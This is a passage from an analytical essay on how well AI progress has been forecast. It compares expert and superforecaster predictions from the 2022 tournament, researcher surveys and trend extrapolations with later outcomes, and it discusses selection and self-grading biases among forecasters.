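They checked it against several simpler extrapolations, which gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Most of these start from METR's report or from data published by Anthropic, so they are less independent than they look. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel brought its date for superhuman AI forward from 2031 to about 2028, and that Christiano, long the best-known advocate of a gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon. Many of the forecasters who changed their views were reacting to one measurement at one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests.

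### The 2022 tournament

Expert judgement has a better-documented record, thanks mainly to the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict. In 2022 it brought together 89 experts on catastrophic risks and 80 superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes the contest, which ran for four months in four stages and rewarded both accuracy and written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. Participants stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October, a month before ChatGPT was released.

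The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability that each group of forecasters had given to what later happened in AI. By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the 172 questions.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
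| Score reached on QuALITY, questions on long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The experts' forecast for the olympiad was about the same as Christiano's in his bet with Yudkowsky. The four results aren't independent, because the surprisingly fast improvement of language models explains most of them. Treated as a single surprise, they favour the experts over the superforecasters by perhaps 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent.

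The forecasters were far too optimistic about green technology, so they were not simply pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, so the experts' advantage on AI did not carry over to other subjects.

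The scoring also included two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either rule. The group's median forecast was much better than a typical member's, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. This is the strongest evidence in the literature for simple extrapolation, but many of the questions concerned rare events or slow-moving quantities, on which a mechanical rule is bound to do well.

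The institute had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run views to trust, but it found almost no correlation between the two. The 421-person survey, which the AI Digest ran and Epoch AI analysed, produced much the same result for AI alone. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 benchmark scores about as well as people who expected it later.

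### Surveys of researchers

In the largest surveys of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median respondent in 2022 gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by about 2060. In 2023, the median date was 2047. The 2023 survey also asked when machines could take over every *occupation*, and the median answer was 2116. Since an occupation is made up of tasks, the 69-year gap comes mostly from the wording. A reader's comment on *The case for AGI by 2030* notes that the 2023 respondents didn't expect AI to write simple Python programs until 2025, though it could probably already do so when they were surveyed.

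The Forecasting Research Institute now asks a standing panel of experts the same questions repeatedly, so that changes in the results don't come from surveying different people. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale of technological importance, where 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Ratings rose slowly over nine months, from 7.9 to 8.1 among experts who had answered both times and from 7.5 to 7.9 among superforecasters. Separately, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, with a median date of 2050 if so.

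People answering that question predict what their colleagues will think, not when AGI will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its description of an earlier question of this type after criticism from titotal, according to a note on its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also forecast METR's 80% time horizon for the end of 2026. The longest at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. Before the survey had closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The median expert forecast that an AI would first reach eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster said 2028. GPT-6 Astra was at about seven hours in November 2026, by the rough conversion from its 50% horizon.

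### Trends against intuition

When the AI Futures Project rebuilt its model in 2025, it guessed that extending quantitative trends has a better record than intuition. Five cases allow a partial test, because each has both a trend to extend and a recorded human judgement.

The first is in *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, which compares one of the model's inputs, Epoch AI's range for yearly growth in spending on the largest training run, with what the 2022 tournament's forecasters expected. The second is Cotra's choice of a rate of algorithmic progress, which she set below the trend in her main source. The others are the expert panel's forecast of the 80% horizon, Cotra's forecast of the 50% horizon, and the revenue survey.

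| Quantity | Trend | Judgement | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 20% | Roughly 70% to 100% |
| Yearly gain from algorithms | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold | 3-fold or more |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 5.8 hours | 3.4 hours | About 7 hours by November |
| 50% time horizon, end of 2026 | Just under 20 hours | 24 hours | About 40 hours by November |
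| Annualized revenue, end of 2025 | $15 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

(The 5.8 hours assumes METR's doubling time of 131 days, and the spending outcome divides Epoch AI's measured growth in spending and price together by the improvement in price.)

Trends did better in the first three rows, by a wide margin in the first. Over five years, growth of 20% a year multiplies spending by 2.5, and growth of 91% multiplies it by 26. Part of that margin is hindsight, because Epoch AI set its range after ChatGPT's release and the tournament ended before it. Judgement did slightly better in the last two rows. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours had about a quarter less error than the slow trend because she allowed for recent acceleration. Her forecasts for 2025, which she scored on her blog Planned Obsolescence, were too high for nearly every benchmark and far too low for revenue, which she put at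 $17 billion. She suspects the survey's starting figure for revenue was out of date. With a starting figure of $6.4 billion, the same growth would have given her $24 billion.

The central forecasts in all the rows were too low, whichever way people made them. Judgement did worst when people used it to adjust a trend downward, and helped a little when they used it to adjust one upward. Upward adjustments don't always help, though. AI 2027's fast curve, which added acceleration, produced one of the larger overestimates and was about four times too high for the 80% horizon at the end of 2025.

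Two cases from late 2025 count more clearly against the trends. Kokotajlo's new model conflicted with his intuition that automated coding could not be more than five years away. He decided that the intuition was probably wrong and moved his dates later, but evidence from 2026 fit the intuition better. Anthropic's official position was that AI matching Nobel Prize winners in most fields would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt gave that a 6% chance, mainly because METR's trend implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours by the end of 2026. The actual horizon was two and a half times that.

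Anthropic's forecast may still turn out wrong. Greenblatt proposed counting it as falsified if by July 2027 AI clearly can't automate AI research, remote scientific work or most remote office jobs, and late in 2026 no model had automated AI research. But the trend he relied on was less accurate than he expected, and so was his view that AI would speed up research substantially only at a much higher level of ability.

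Few analytical models have been shown to predict known outcomes better than a trend line. The time-horizon model by Whitfill and colleagues, for example, matched METR's seven-month trend for 2026, so it was no more accurate than that trend.

### Forgotten models and friendly graders

People mostly re-read the old forecasts that turned out well. Collier's interview exists because *What 2026 Looks Like* was one of them. If twenty people had each written such an essay in 2021, and each had a 5% chance of doing as well by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. Nobody knows how many scenarios from 2021 have been forgotten, so the essay's success is good evidence of Kokotajlo's skill as a forecaster, but weaker than if somebody had picked him out in advance.

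Successful models are also more likely to be remembered than failed ones. The AI Futures Project says brain-based forecasts have a surprisingly good record, citing Moravec, Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. Around 2000, Kurzweil and Legg did predict human-level AI in the late 2020s. Moravec originally predicted it for 2010 and later moved his date to 2040. If Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts count as successes, Moravec's 2010 date has to count as a failure, along with any similar calculations that have been forgotten.

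Some forecasters graded their own predictions. The AI Futures Project grades AI 2027, Cotra scored herself, and Kokotajlo was one of the two graders of his own essay. To their credit, they published unfavorable results, including the 17% for research speed-up, which came from their own spreadsheet. They tend to be lenient where a prediction is vague. Kokotajlo conceded that his propaganda prediction had missed, but thought it possible that the effect was exactly as large as he had said and that nobody had noticed. An outside grader would probably have marked it wrong. Having Claude do the grading, as Aschenbrenner's grader did, removes the author's interest but not the problem of choosing which claims to grade.

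The last worry is that modellers may choose inputs that lead to the conclusion they already hold. In August 2026 Kokotajlo was reassured that three methods, based on time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue, gave nearly the same date for an automated coder, but he had guessed the parameters of all three himself. The modellers acknowledged that their existing views might have biased them. They tried not to look at results while choosing parameters, though Lifland did look at one set before settling his. Three months later they were revising all their dates. Still, the models can't simply have reproduced their makers' beliefs, because Kokotajlo changed his mind to match the model in 2025, and Lifland's own median was then a year and a half later than his model's.

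A tournament avoids most of this because other people write the questions and set the rules before anyone knows the answers. The next batch of questions from 2022 comes due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave it a 1% chance and domain experts 9%.
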